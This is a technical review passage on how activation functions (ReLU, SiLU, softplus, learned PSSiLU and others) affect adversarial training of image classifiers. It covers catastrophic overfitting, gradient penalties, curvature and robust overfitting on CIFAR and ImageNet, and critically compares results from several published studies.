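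The combinations show the effect of the activation function more clearly. Adding softplus to masking raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points, and adding it to stride 2 raised it by 2.0, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points respectively. Masking and stride 2 together did no better than stride 2 alone. About two points is therefore a fairer estimate of what softplus contributes once training is stable. The best combination is still 1.8 points behind a ReLU network trained with PGD-10. Li and colleagues report no softplus network trained with PGD-10, so it is unclear whether the two-point gain is related to single-step attacks.

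The CIFAR-10 runs of Xie and colleagues, which used PGD-1 and a ResNet-18, suggest a gain of similar size. Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 points over ReLU, and GELU raised it by 0.7. SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU, and their training errors were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points. Those networks failed to fit the training data, whereas better gradients should improve the fit.

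Harder settings change the ranking of the fixes. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, stride 2 fell to 0% accuracy under PGD-50, while softplus kept 25.2% and the first-layer weight penalty kept 25.1%. The weight penalty also had much higher clean accuracy than softplus, at 59.3% compared with 35.2%. On WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, FGSM with a random start collapsed. Softplus reached 44.1% under AutoAttack and stride 2 reached 46.0%, both well below the 52.2% from PGD-10 with ReLU.

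A smooth activation function does not always prevent the collapse. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, an image model that uses smooth activations, on ImageNet with randomly started FGSM. Robustness collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD-100.

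### Other explanations of the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attributes catastrophic overfitting to weight drift. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. In finer-grained runs, robust accuracy fell only after the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction had decayed from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. This agrees with Teymourian and colleagues that the gradient becomes unreliable before robust accuracy falls.

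Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69–77% of its value. If the training loss barely changes in that direction, nothing pulls the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops. Together with a modified loss it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, four points above the best single-step result of Li and colleagues, and it doesn't involve the activation function. (The recipes differ in too many ways for that gap to measure any one of them.)

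The two accounts are compatible because one describes the collapsed network, whose loss is sharply bent, and the other describes how the weights drift to that state. A smoother activation might slow the drift by making the sharply bent region harder to reach, but Pan's experiments did not vary the activation function.

Sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but by any amount, pose a further difficulty for the smoothness explanation. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), single-step training against these attacks gave 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for 20-step training. They show that the gradient of the adversarial loss can change abruptly even when the network's outputs vary smoothly with the weights, because a different perturbation can become the worst one. For example, if two perturbations give losses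 of θ and −θ for a weight θ, each loss is smooth, but the worst case is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation removes the kinks inside the network but not this one. Zhong and colleagues instead smoothed the adversarial loss, using soft labels and a loss function that trades off clean and robust accuracy.

### Why a gradient penalty needs the second derivative

For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_xL$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible rise is $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1$, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Training can therefore skip the attack and penalise that sum on unaltered images:

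$$\lambda_1 L(x) + \lambda_2\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_1$$

Updating the weights requires taking a derivative with respect to the input and then differentiating that derivative with respect to the weights, a procedure called double backpropagation.

A network with one hidden unit shows what happens. Let $f = a\,\sigma(u)$ with $u = wx + b$, and let the loss be $\ell(f)$. The input gradient and its derivative with respect to the bias b are

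$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \ell'(f)\,a\,w\,\sigma'(u)$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \ell''(f)\,a^2w\,\sigma'(u)^2 + \ell'(f)\,a\,w\,\sigma''(u)$$

The first term of the second line depends only on the activation's slope, so it remains with ReLU. The second term, which accounts for how b changes that slope, depends on σ″. For ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the kink, where it is an infinitely narrow spike. Inputs almost never land exactly on the kink, and the software returns zero for σ″.

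That zero is the wrong derivative for the average penalty. If a and w are 1, ℓ′ is held constant at 1, and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the penalty is 1 for every input that turns the unit on and 0 for the rest, so its average is the share of inputs that turn the unit on. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 lifts this share from 50% to 54%. The average penalty rises at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of b, even though the computed derivative is zero for every input.

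Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem because its outer step holds the perturbation fixed and differentiates the loss once, so only the first derivative σ′ appears. If the missing second derivative matters, ReLU should do far worse than a smooth function under a gradient penalty and only slightly worse, if at all, under PGD training.

### The penalty with and without ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran that comparison on ImageNet. They replaced the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which cut clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the network for three epochs to recover it. They fine-tuned the ReLU network in the same way. They then trained each network for 50 epochs with either a gradient penalty or PGD-3, using the same recipe, and evaluated it with AutoAttack at 4/255.

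| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth functions gain more than 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty, which requires a second derivative, but only 1.0 and 1.8 points under PGD-3, which doesn't.

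The PGD-3 rows also give a second measurement of the effect that Xie and colleagues put at 9.3 points for SiLU, on the same architecture and with the same perturbation limit. However, this experiment started from pre-trained weights, trained with PGD-3 instead of PGD-1, used heavier augmentation and weight averaging, and tested with a stronger attack. Starting from weights learned for ReLU may have handicapped the smooth networks, but it would be surprising if that accounted for most of the difference between the two measurements.

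The gradient penalty does work well on a network designed around smooth activations. A base-size Swin Transformer reached 51.58% robust accuracy with the penalty and 56.12% with PGD-3, and the penalty took about 63% as much computing time per batch as PGD-3.

σ″ may not explain the whole ReLU failure. The comparison used only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks crashed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a starting learning rate. The penalty's weight updates can also be useful in a ReLU network even though they are inaccurate. Li and colleagues had combined a gradient penalty with FGSM training in a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, where it prevented the collapse and gave 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, that network relied less on the penalty, because much of its robustness came from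 training on FGSM examples.

### Tests of the missing term

A direct test comes from outside robustness research. In *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, Rowan (2025) trained small networks to solve a differential equation by minimising an energy that contains the network's derivative with respect to its input. The weight updates therefore depend on σ″, as they do with the gradient penalty. A ReLU network with 50 hidden units failed on a simple one-dimensional problem whose solution it could represent. Rowan compared PyTorch's derivatives with ones worked out by hand and found that PyTorch had omitted the spike in σ″.

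Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, fixed the failure, but this could be due to some other advantage of the squared function. A more convincing test kept ReLU and replaced PyTorch's gradients with finite differences, which nudge each weight up and down and measure the change in the energy. The ReLU network then reached a lower energy and a more accurate solution. Repeating this test on a ResNet-50 is impractical because finite differences need two evaluations of the loss for each of its roughly 25 million weights.

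An earlier paper, *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019), showed that input-gradient penalties on ReLU networks jump as the weights change, but argued that the jumps matter little in practice because training averages over batches. In the one-unit example, each input's penalty jumps from 0 to 1 as b grows, while the average over many inputs changes gradually. Averaging therefore addresses the concern about instability, but the bias remains because the derivative computed for the batch is an average of zeros.

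### Smoothed ReLU in proofs

Theoretical papers often replace ReLU with a smoothed version because their proofs need derivatives that ReLU lacks, not to improve performance. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that adversarial training steers a two-layer network towards features that resist perturbation. Their activation is zero for z ≤ 0, $z^q/(q\varrho^{q-1})$ for z between 0 and a threshold ϱ, and $z-(1-1/q)\varrho$ above it. They use this activation for both adversarial and standard training, so the proof doesn't show whether smoothing beats ReLU. With q = 3, their main case, the maximum activation curvature is 2/ϱ. Because ϱ shrinks as the dimension of the data grows, the function bends more sharply in higher dimensions, though it remains smooth. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise requires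 a twice continuously differentiable activation to prove that a single short gradient step can usually change a network's classification. The paper conjectures that the result also holds for ReLU, so it treats smoothness as a convenience of the proof.

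## Low-curvature activations and robust overfitting on CIFAR

Singla and colleagues argued that SiLU and similar functions help because they have low curvature, and that smoothness itself doesn't matter. They were explaining robust overfitting rather than gradient quality. On their account, low curvature acts as a regulariser that stops the network from fitting the training images too closely, so robust accuracy on the test images doesn't decay late in training.

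Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They used PGD-10, a much stronger attack than the single-step one in the 2020 ImageNet experiments. The perturbation limit was 8/255 and the step size was 2/255. Each run lasted 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They held out 10% of the training images to pick the best checkpoint and tested with PGD-20 from five random starts.

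### From the activation's curvature to the smallest successful perturbation

The theoretical part of the argument concerns a two-class classifier with a single output f(x), which assigns class 1 when f(x) is negative. An image in class 1 has margin c = −f(x), the amount by which an attack has to raise f. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of f with respect to the image. The largest eigenvalue of H, written ν, is the curvature of f in the direction where it curves upward most.

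If f is close to quadratic near the image, a perturbation of Euclidean length r can raise f by at most $\lVert g\rVert r + \nu r^2/2$. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the left side of a bound that Singla and colleagues took from earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)\;\le\;\lVert\delta^*\rVert\;\le\;\frac{|g^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g^\top u)^2}}-1\right)$$

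Here δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and u is the eigenvector for ν. The right side is the distance an attack must move along u to change the classification.

With a margin of 1 and a gradient of norm 1, a linear f would need a perturbation of length 1. The lower bound on that length is 0.83 at ν = 0.5 and 0.46 at ν = 5, where curvature accounts for more than half of the required rise.

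The activation function enters through the Hessian, as it does for the loss in single-step training. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = w_2^\top\sigma(w_1x)$,

$$\nabla_x^2 f = w_1^\top\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma''(w_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,w_1$$

A network's weights can offset a difference in curvature between activation functions. For example, if two units have input sums of zero and equal outgoing weights, a SiLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 adds the same curvature to the output as a LiSHT (x tanh(x)) unit with an incoming weight of 1.

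Singla and colleagues checked whether trained networks cancel the effect in this way. They measured the largest eigenvalue on a batch of test images for ResNet-18s with LiSHT, GELU, Mish and SiLU. It was larger for the functions with higher curvature, so the weights did not fully compensate.

They present the analysis as intuition and say outright that they do not rigorously prove a monotonic relationship between robustness and activation curvature. The bound also holds the margin and the gradient fixed, which a change of activation function won't do. If the margin in the example drops from 1 to 0.5, the lower bound at ν = 0.5 is 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.46 at ν = 5 with the full margin. Halving the margin undoes a tenfold reduction in bending. (The bound also measures perturbations by Euclidean length, while the experiments limit the change to each pixel.)

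A bigger problem is that this argument does not match the claim about overfitting. The bound applies equally to training and test images, so if low curvature makes a network harder to fool, it should raise robust accuracy on the training set as well as the test set.

### Final and best checkpoints

Robust accuracy on the training set fell substantially. The gap in the table is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, both at the end of training. The last column gives robust test accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images.

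| Dataset | Activation | Curvature | Training, final | Test, final | Gap | Test, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.1 | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | unbounded | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.2 | 51.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.1 | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.8 | 49.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 49.41% |
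| CIFAR-100 | LiSHT | 2 | 93.58% | 18.62% | 75.0 | 22.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | unbounded | 79.87% | 18.81% | 61.1 | 25.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 0.80 | 57.96% | 21.56% | 36.4 | 26.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mish | 0.64 | 39.65% | 24.27% | 15.4 | 25.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 0.5 | 37.81% | 24.29% | 13.5 | 25.82% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between robust training and test accuracy is 33.2 points with ReLU and 7.2 with SiLU. The gap is smaller because the SiLU network fits the training set less well, not because it generalises better. Its robust accuracy is 26.3 points lower than the ReLU network's on the training images and 0.3 points lower on the test images.

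The evidence for low-curvature activations is stronger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, SiLU's robust test accuracy is 5.5 points higher than ReLU's, and its clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher. However, SiLU's gap between robust training and robust test accuracy is 47.5 points smaller than ReLU's, and about 42 of those points come from lower training accuracy.

Early stopping removes SiLU's gain in robustness on CIFAR-100, where ReLU reaches 25.91% robust accuracy and SiLU 25.82% at their best checkpoints. SiLU is still about a point ahead in clean accuracy (52.18% against 51.05%). On CIFAR-10, where SiLU had no robustness gain even without early stopping, ReLU is ahead by 1.7 points in robust accuracy and 1.1 in clean accuracy. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs,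 so many of the differences in the last column are too small to rank the functions.

A SiLU network can train to the end without losing much robustness. Its robust accuracy falls by 0.5 points between the best and final checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and by 1.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.8 and 7.1 for ReLU. Singla and colleagues value this because clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping early preserves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. For ReLU on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint instead of the final one keeps the 1.8 points of robust accuracy but gives up 2.1 points of clean accuracy. SiLU avoids this tradeoff, but on CIFAR-10 the ReLU network has higher clean accuracy at either checkpoint.

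Their learning curves make the contrast look starker because they plot loss as well as error. ReLU's robust test loss climbs after the first cut in the learning rate, while SiLU's keeps falling. But loss can climb without a drop in accuracy. If the probability a network gives to the correct class drops from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, even though its prediction was almost certainly wrong already.

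The gaps also appear to combine accuracies measured with two different attacks. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Singla and colleagues measured both training and test accuracy with PGD-10. The published version has the same training figures but uses the stronger PGD-20 on the test images, which adds a few tenths of a point to each gap. That is negligible for a gap of 33 points but matters for a gap of one or two.

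### Varying curvature within one family

LiSHT, GELU and SiLU differ in more than curvature. The family $x\,s(\beta x)$, whose curvature is β/2, allows a more systematic test of curvature's effect. Singla and colleagues trained networks with five activations from this family on CIFAR-10 and reported results for the final checkpoints.

| β | Curvature | Training, robust | Test, robust | Gap | Test, clean |
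|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.8 | 73.57% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.1 | 83.39% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.1 | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.6 | 83.57% |

The gap grows with each increase in β, as they predicted. Robust test accuracy also grows, though we would expect it to fall if low curvature made networks more robust. At β = 0.5 the gap almost vanishes because the network performs poorly overall, with a clean accuracy 10 points below that of the β = 10 network.

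The most robust ResNet-18 they report on CIFAR-10 uses β = 10, which gives it ten times the curvature of SiLU. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points in robust accuracy and 1.24 in clean accuracy. The workshop version reported a robust accuracy lead of 0.7 points under a weaker attack, so the lead roughly halved under the stronger one, and both figures are close to noise. As β increases, the family approaches ReLU, which ended at 49.25%, so test accuracy can't keep rising with β. Yu and colleagues later proposed that an intermediate curvature is best.

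The β = 10 network also shows that the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor measure of robust overfitting, which is the drop in test accuracy as training goes on. Its gap of 38.6 points is larger than ReLU's, but its early-stopped accuracy works out to about 51.4%, so it lost less than a point by the end of training, while ReLU lost 1.8.

Curvature alone does not determine the gap. LiSHT and the β = 4 function both have a curvature of 2, but their gaps are 45.1 and 33.1 points, respectively. LiSHT's output is as large for negative inputs as for positive inputs of the same size, and its slope runs from about −1 to about 1, whereas the β = 4 function's output is close to zero for very negative inputs. The total change in slope may matter as much as how abruptly the slope changes.

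### Leaky ReLU and the role of the kink

To separate curvature from smoothness, Singla and colleagues trained Leaky ReLU networks with different slopes k for negative inputs. They used the jump in slope at the kink, |1 − k|, as the approximate curvature. The figures are again for final checkpoints on CIFAR-10.

| k | Jump in slope | Training, robust | Test, robust | Gap | Test, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
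| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.0 | 79.56% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.4 | 83.56% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64% | 49.34% | 20.3 | 84.21% |
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 82.46% | 49.47% | 33.0 | 83.73% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89% | 48.16% | 37.7 | 83.01% |

The gap shrinks as the jump in slope gets smaller, just as it did when β was lowered. At k = 0.5 the activation still has a kink, but the gap is an eighth of the gap at k = 0, so the mere presence of a kink does not explain why ReLU networks overfit.

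In the two sweeps, which use PGD-10 training, leaky ReLU with k = 0.2, which has a kink, performs almost the same as the smooth function $x\,s(2x)$. Their robust training accuracies are 69.64% and 69.65%, their robust test accuracies are 49.34% and 49.60%, and their clean accuracies differ by 0.8 points. This is strong evidence against smoothness as the cause of the smaller gap, and it fits the small gains that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found for smooth functions under PGD-3.

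It is weaker evidence for curvature, because both sweeps also move the activation function towards a straight line. A Leaky ReLU with k = 0.5 is closer to linear than ReLU, so a network built from it has less capacity per unit. Reproducing one ReLU exactly takes two of these units:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \frac{\ell_k(x) + k\,\ell_k(-x)}{1-k^2}$$

where $\ell_k$ is Leaky ReLU. A network with less capacity would also fit its training set less well and show a smaller gap. The two sweeps can't tell low curvature from low nonlinearity.

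Robust test accuracy stays between 48.2% and 49.6% across the Leaky ReLU sweep, while training accuracy varies by 33 points. ReLU's robust test accuracy is 49.47% in this table but 49.25% in the earlier one, for what appears to be the same network, with identical training and clean accuracies. Singla and colleagues do not explain this 0.22-point difference, which is larger than the 0.15-point advantage of k = 0.3 over ReLU.

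A later comparison also found no clear advantage for smooth functions as a class. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared seven functions they classed as smooth with four they classed as non-smooth, under three variants of the training attack and two learning-rate settings. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU in either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it in both. They measured robustness in this comparison with FGSM, an attack too weak to settle small differences.

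### Width

If a low-curvature activation limits what a network can fit, its effect should depend on the network's size. Singla and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-28 networks of different widths with ReLU and with SiLU, and averaged the robust test error over the last three epochs.

As ReLU networks grew, their test error fell, then rose, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. SiLU networks did not show this rise. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which has roughly 14 times as many weights.

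At a width factor of 15, however, the two activation functions performed equally well. Singla and colleagues concluded that low-curvature activations may not be useful in very wide models. The averages also come from the end of training, when robust overfitting puts ReLU at a disadvantage. Early stopping might have reduced SiLU's lead in the narrower networks, as it did for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

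### An independent test with the opposite effect on training accuracy

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested SiLU, Mish and GELU in the same year, as part of a larger study of robust overfitting. They also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but trained for 150 epochs with PGD-7 and tested with AutoAttack. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results are:

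| Activation | Training, final | Test, final | Gap | Test, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 | 45.4% |
| GELU | 96.8% | 38.9% | 57.9 | 43.3% |
| Mish | 94.7% | 40.2% | 54.5 | 46.3% |
| SiLU | 94.4% | 40.0% | 54.4 | 46.3% |

Here the smooth functions fit the training images better than ReLU, and the gap grows. Singla and colleagues saw the opposite, as did Xie and colleagues with single-step training on the same dataset, where SiLU's training error was higher than ReLU's.

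SiLU still overfitted a little less than ReLU, losing 6.3 points between the best and final checkpoints while ReLU lost 8.2. But Stutz and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. They concluded that the three functions do not significantly affect robust overfitting. The reversal in training accuracy is far too large to be sampling error. The two recipes differ in the number of attack steps, the learning-rate schedule and the share of images used for training, and nobody has isolated which of these differences, if any, caused the reversal.

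Plain weight decay can produce the pattern that Singla and colleagues attributed to curvature. In their *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz and colleagues report a ReLU network trained with a weight decay of 0.05. Its robust training accuracy was 67.2%, about 22 points below their standard ReLU network. Its final test accuracy was 41.9%, or 4.7 points higher, and its best checkpoint reached 45.2%, almost the same as before. SiLU had done the same on CIFAR-100: a much worse fit to the training set, a better final checkpoint and an unchanged best one. (They give their standard weight decay as 0.005, but they list a separate run at 0.005 with quite different results, so the standard value was probably 0.0005, as in the runs of Singla and colleagues.)

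Weight decay also affects smooth functions differently from ReLU. Halving every input to a ReLU only halves its outputs, but halving the inputs to a SiLU moves them towards zero, where the function is close to the straight line x/2. If strong weight decay shrinks the inputs to the activations, it makes a SiLU network more nearly linear, but not a ReLU network. Singla and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for every function, so their comparison may partly measure how well that value suits each one. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) instead selects the weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU, from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, before comparing them.

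## Activation functions with learned shapes

Singla and colleagues set the sharpness, β, of their activation functions by hand. Their most robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used β = 10, whereas SiLU has β = 1. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) made such parameters trainable, so that adversarial training adjusts the activation function along with the weights. When they trained a large network on CIFAR-10 plus six million generated images, fixed SiLU and softplus did worse than ReLU, but the trainable versions of both did better than ReLU.

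### Changing one region at a time

Dai and colleagues used six activation functions to study which part of ReLU's shape matters for robustness. Each has a single parameter α that changes its shape for negative inputs, for inputs near zero or for positive inputs. Each can match ReLU or come arbitrarily close to it.

| Region | Function | Formula | Closest to ReLU at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inputs | PReLU | $\alpha x$ for x ≤ 0, $x$ for x > 0 | α = 0 |
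| Negative inputs | PELU | $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for x ≤ 0, $x$ for x > 0 | α = 0 |
| Near zero | PSiLU | $x\,s(\alpha x)$ | large α |
| Near zero | PSoftplus | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | large α |
| Positive inputs | PReLU+ | 0 for x ≤ 0, $\alpha x$ for x > 0 | α = 1 |
| Positive inputs | ReBLU | 0 for x ≤ 0, $x+\alpha(\sqrt{x^2+1}-1)$ for x > 0 | α = 0 |

PSiLU and PSoftplus are smooth for every positive α. ReBLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1 whatever the value of α. As the input grows, the slope rises towards 1 + α.

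They first trained ResNet-18s on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with α fixed at a range of values. Normally trained networks have almost no robustness to strong attacks, so they used two weak ones. They ran Square Attack with only 1,000 queries, and they searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which a four-step PGD attack succeeds. Both measures gave the same picture:

- For negative inputs, robustness was higher when the function gave positive outputs (α < 0), though it fell again when α became strongly negative.
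- Near zero, robustness rose as α increased beyond 1 and later declined.
- For positive inputs, there was no consistent trend.

The trends near zero and for negative inputs also appeared on CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

In the 2022 workshop version, Dai and colleagues repeated the sweeps on ResNet-18s trained with PGD-10 at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The finding for negative inputs reversed, with robust accuracy for PReLU and PELU ranging from about 44% to 48% and peaking at α = 0, where both functions are ReLU. A sharp bend near zero still helped. At their best settings, PSiLU and PSoftplus both exceeded 49%, compared with about 48% for ReLU, 47.5% for SiLU and 44% for softplus. For positive inputs, ReBLU with α above zero improved on ReLU, while accuracy varied less for PReLU+, since a ReLU network can absorb PReLU+'s slope into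 the weights.

The reversal suggests that results from weak attacks on undefended networks poorly predict what works in adversarial training. It also weakens the case for part of the design of PSSiLU, the function Dai and colleagues built from their first set of sweeps.

### PSSiLU

PSSiLU, the parametric shifted SiLU, has two parameters:

$$\text{PSSiLU}_{\alpha,\beta}(x) = \frac{x\,\big(s(\alpha x)-\beta\big)}{1-\beta},\qquad \alpha>0,\; 0\le\beta<1$$

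The parameter α controls how sharply the function bends near zero, and β controls its slope for very negative inputs. For large positive inputs, the sigmoid approaches 1 and the function approaches x. For very negative inputs, the sigmoid approaches 0 and the function approaches $-\beta x/(1-\beta)$, a line that rises to the left. With β = 0.3, an input of −10 gives an output of about 4.3.

The family includes several functions from earlier comparisons. It reduces to PSiLU when β = 0, to SiLU when β = 0 and α = 1, and to LiSHT, x tanh(x), when β = 0.5 and α = 2. The activation curvature is α/(2(1−β)), so increasing β also increases it slightly.

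In normally trained networks, robustness to the weak attacks rose with β and levelled off at about 0.3. This was the evidence for including β, but similar evidence for PReLU and PELU did not carry over to adversarial training.

### How training sets the parameters

All layers share the same activation parameters, so PSSiLU adds two parameters to the whole network and each of the other functions adds one. Gradient descent updates these parameters together with the weights in the outer step. PSiLU and PSSiLU start as SiLU, PSoftplus starts as softplus, PELU starts as ELU, and the remaining functions start as ReLU.

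PSSiLU adds only two learned parameters to the model, but it overfits without a penalty on β. The preprint therefore adds λ|β| to the loss, with λ = 10. It also clips the gradient for β to 0.01, because a small change in β alters every activation in the network. In a sweep on ResNet-18, accuracy was much lower with no penalty than with λ = 0.1, and it was highest at λ = 10. That value of λ makes the penalty severe. At β = 0.3 it adds 3 to the loss, while a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

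Most runs used PGD-10 for 200 epochs, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (just under 8/255). Dai and colleagues trained one network per setting, all from the same random seed, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test set. Selecting checkpoints this way leaks test information, as Rice and colleagues had pointed out. With only one run per setting, a one-point lead also means little on its own.

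### Results with extra images

The generated images come from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. The main network is WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. The first row of the table shows the main result, and the other rows change the architecture, the loss or the source of extra images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. TinyImages is a set of real photographs, and the researchers used 500,000 of them that resemble CIFAR-10.

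| Network, extra data | Softplus | SiLU | ReLU | PSiLU | PSoftplus | PSSiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, generated | 49.14% | 55.10% | 59.27% | 60.37% | 60.94% | 61.96% |
| ResNet-18, generated | 49.41% | 54.07% | 53.67% | 55.20% | 56.78% | 58.21% |
| VGG-16, generated | 43.8% | 51.0% | 51.3% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-18 with TRADES, generated | 47.5% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
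| WRN-28-10, TinyImages | 45.2% | 54.8% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16, TinyImages | 43.3% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 48.7% | 47.8% |

On WRN-28-10 with generated images, fixed SiLU is 4.2 points below ReLU in robust accuracy, and fixed softplus 10.1 points below. With a trainable α, they instead beat ReLU by 1.1 and 1.7 points. PSSiLU beats it by 2.7 points and also has higher clean accuracy (87.02% against 85.92%). The fixed functions are smooth too, so smoothness alone is not enough to beat ReLU.

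Trainable parameters alone did not clearly improve on ReLU. With the same network and data, PReLU reached 58.74%, PELU 58.90% and PReLU+ 59.13%, all slightly below ReLU's 59.27%. ReBLU was the best of the functions with a kink, at 59.62%, but its 0.35-point gain is too small to distinguish from noise with a single run.

The trainable smooth functions lead in every row with generated images. Their lead is less consistent with TinyImages, where PSSiLU is 1.7 points below ReLU on WRN-28-10 and fixed SiLU is the best of the six functions on VGG-16.

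RobustBench lists the WRN-28-10 with PSSiLU at 61.55% rather than 61.96%. Dai and colleagues used a slightly smaller limit, which may explain some of the difference. Their model was the best WRN-28-10 in its leaderboard category when they published, but later entries with the same architecture and 20 million generated images reach 67.31% and 67.73%. More data and other changes to training increased robustness at least twice as much as PSSiLU did.

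### Extra capacity or a different scale

Dai and colleagues give two explanations for the gain. Trainable functions could make the network more expressive, and they could make optimisation easier. In support of the first, they found that trainable functions reached higher robust accuracy on the training images than fixed ones. They also point out that PSSiLU closes 4.5 points of the 5.6-point gap between a ReLU ResNet-18 and a ReLU WRN-28-10, which has 25.3 million more parameters.

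Greater expressivity can't explain how PSiLU or PSoftplus perform, because a SiLU or softplus network with rescaled weights can compute the same functions. Dai and colleagues make the same argument about PReLU+ and ReLU. The 5.3-point gap between PSiLU and SiLU on WRN-28-10 must therefore come from how training reaches a solution, including the scale at which it starts and the effect of weight decay.

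A plausible explanation for PSiLU's gains is that the inputs to the activations in fixed SiLU networks stay too small, which leaves the networks nearly linear. A trainable α corrects this with a single parameter. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* finds that smooth activations work well in adversarial training only if weight decay excludes the scaling parameters of batch normalisation, which set the size of the activations' inputs in many of these networks. If this explanation is right, tuning weight decay for SiLU should recover much of PSiLU's gain.

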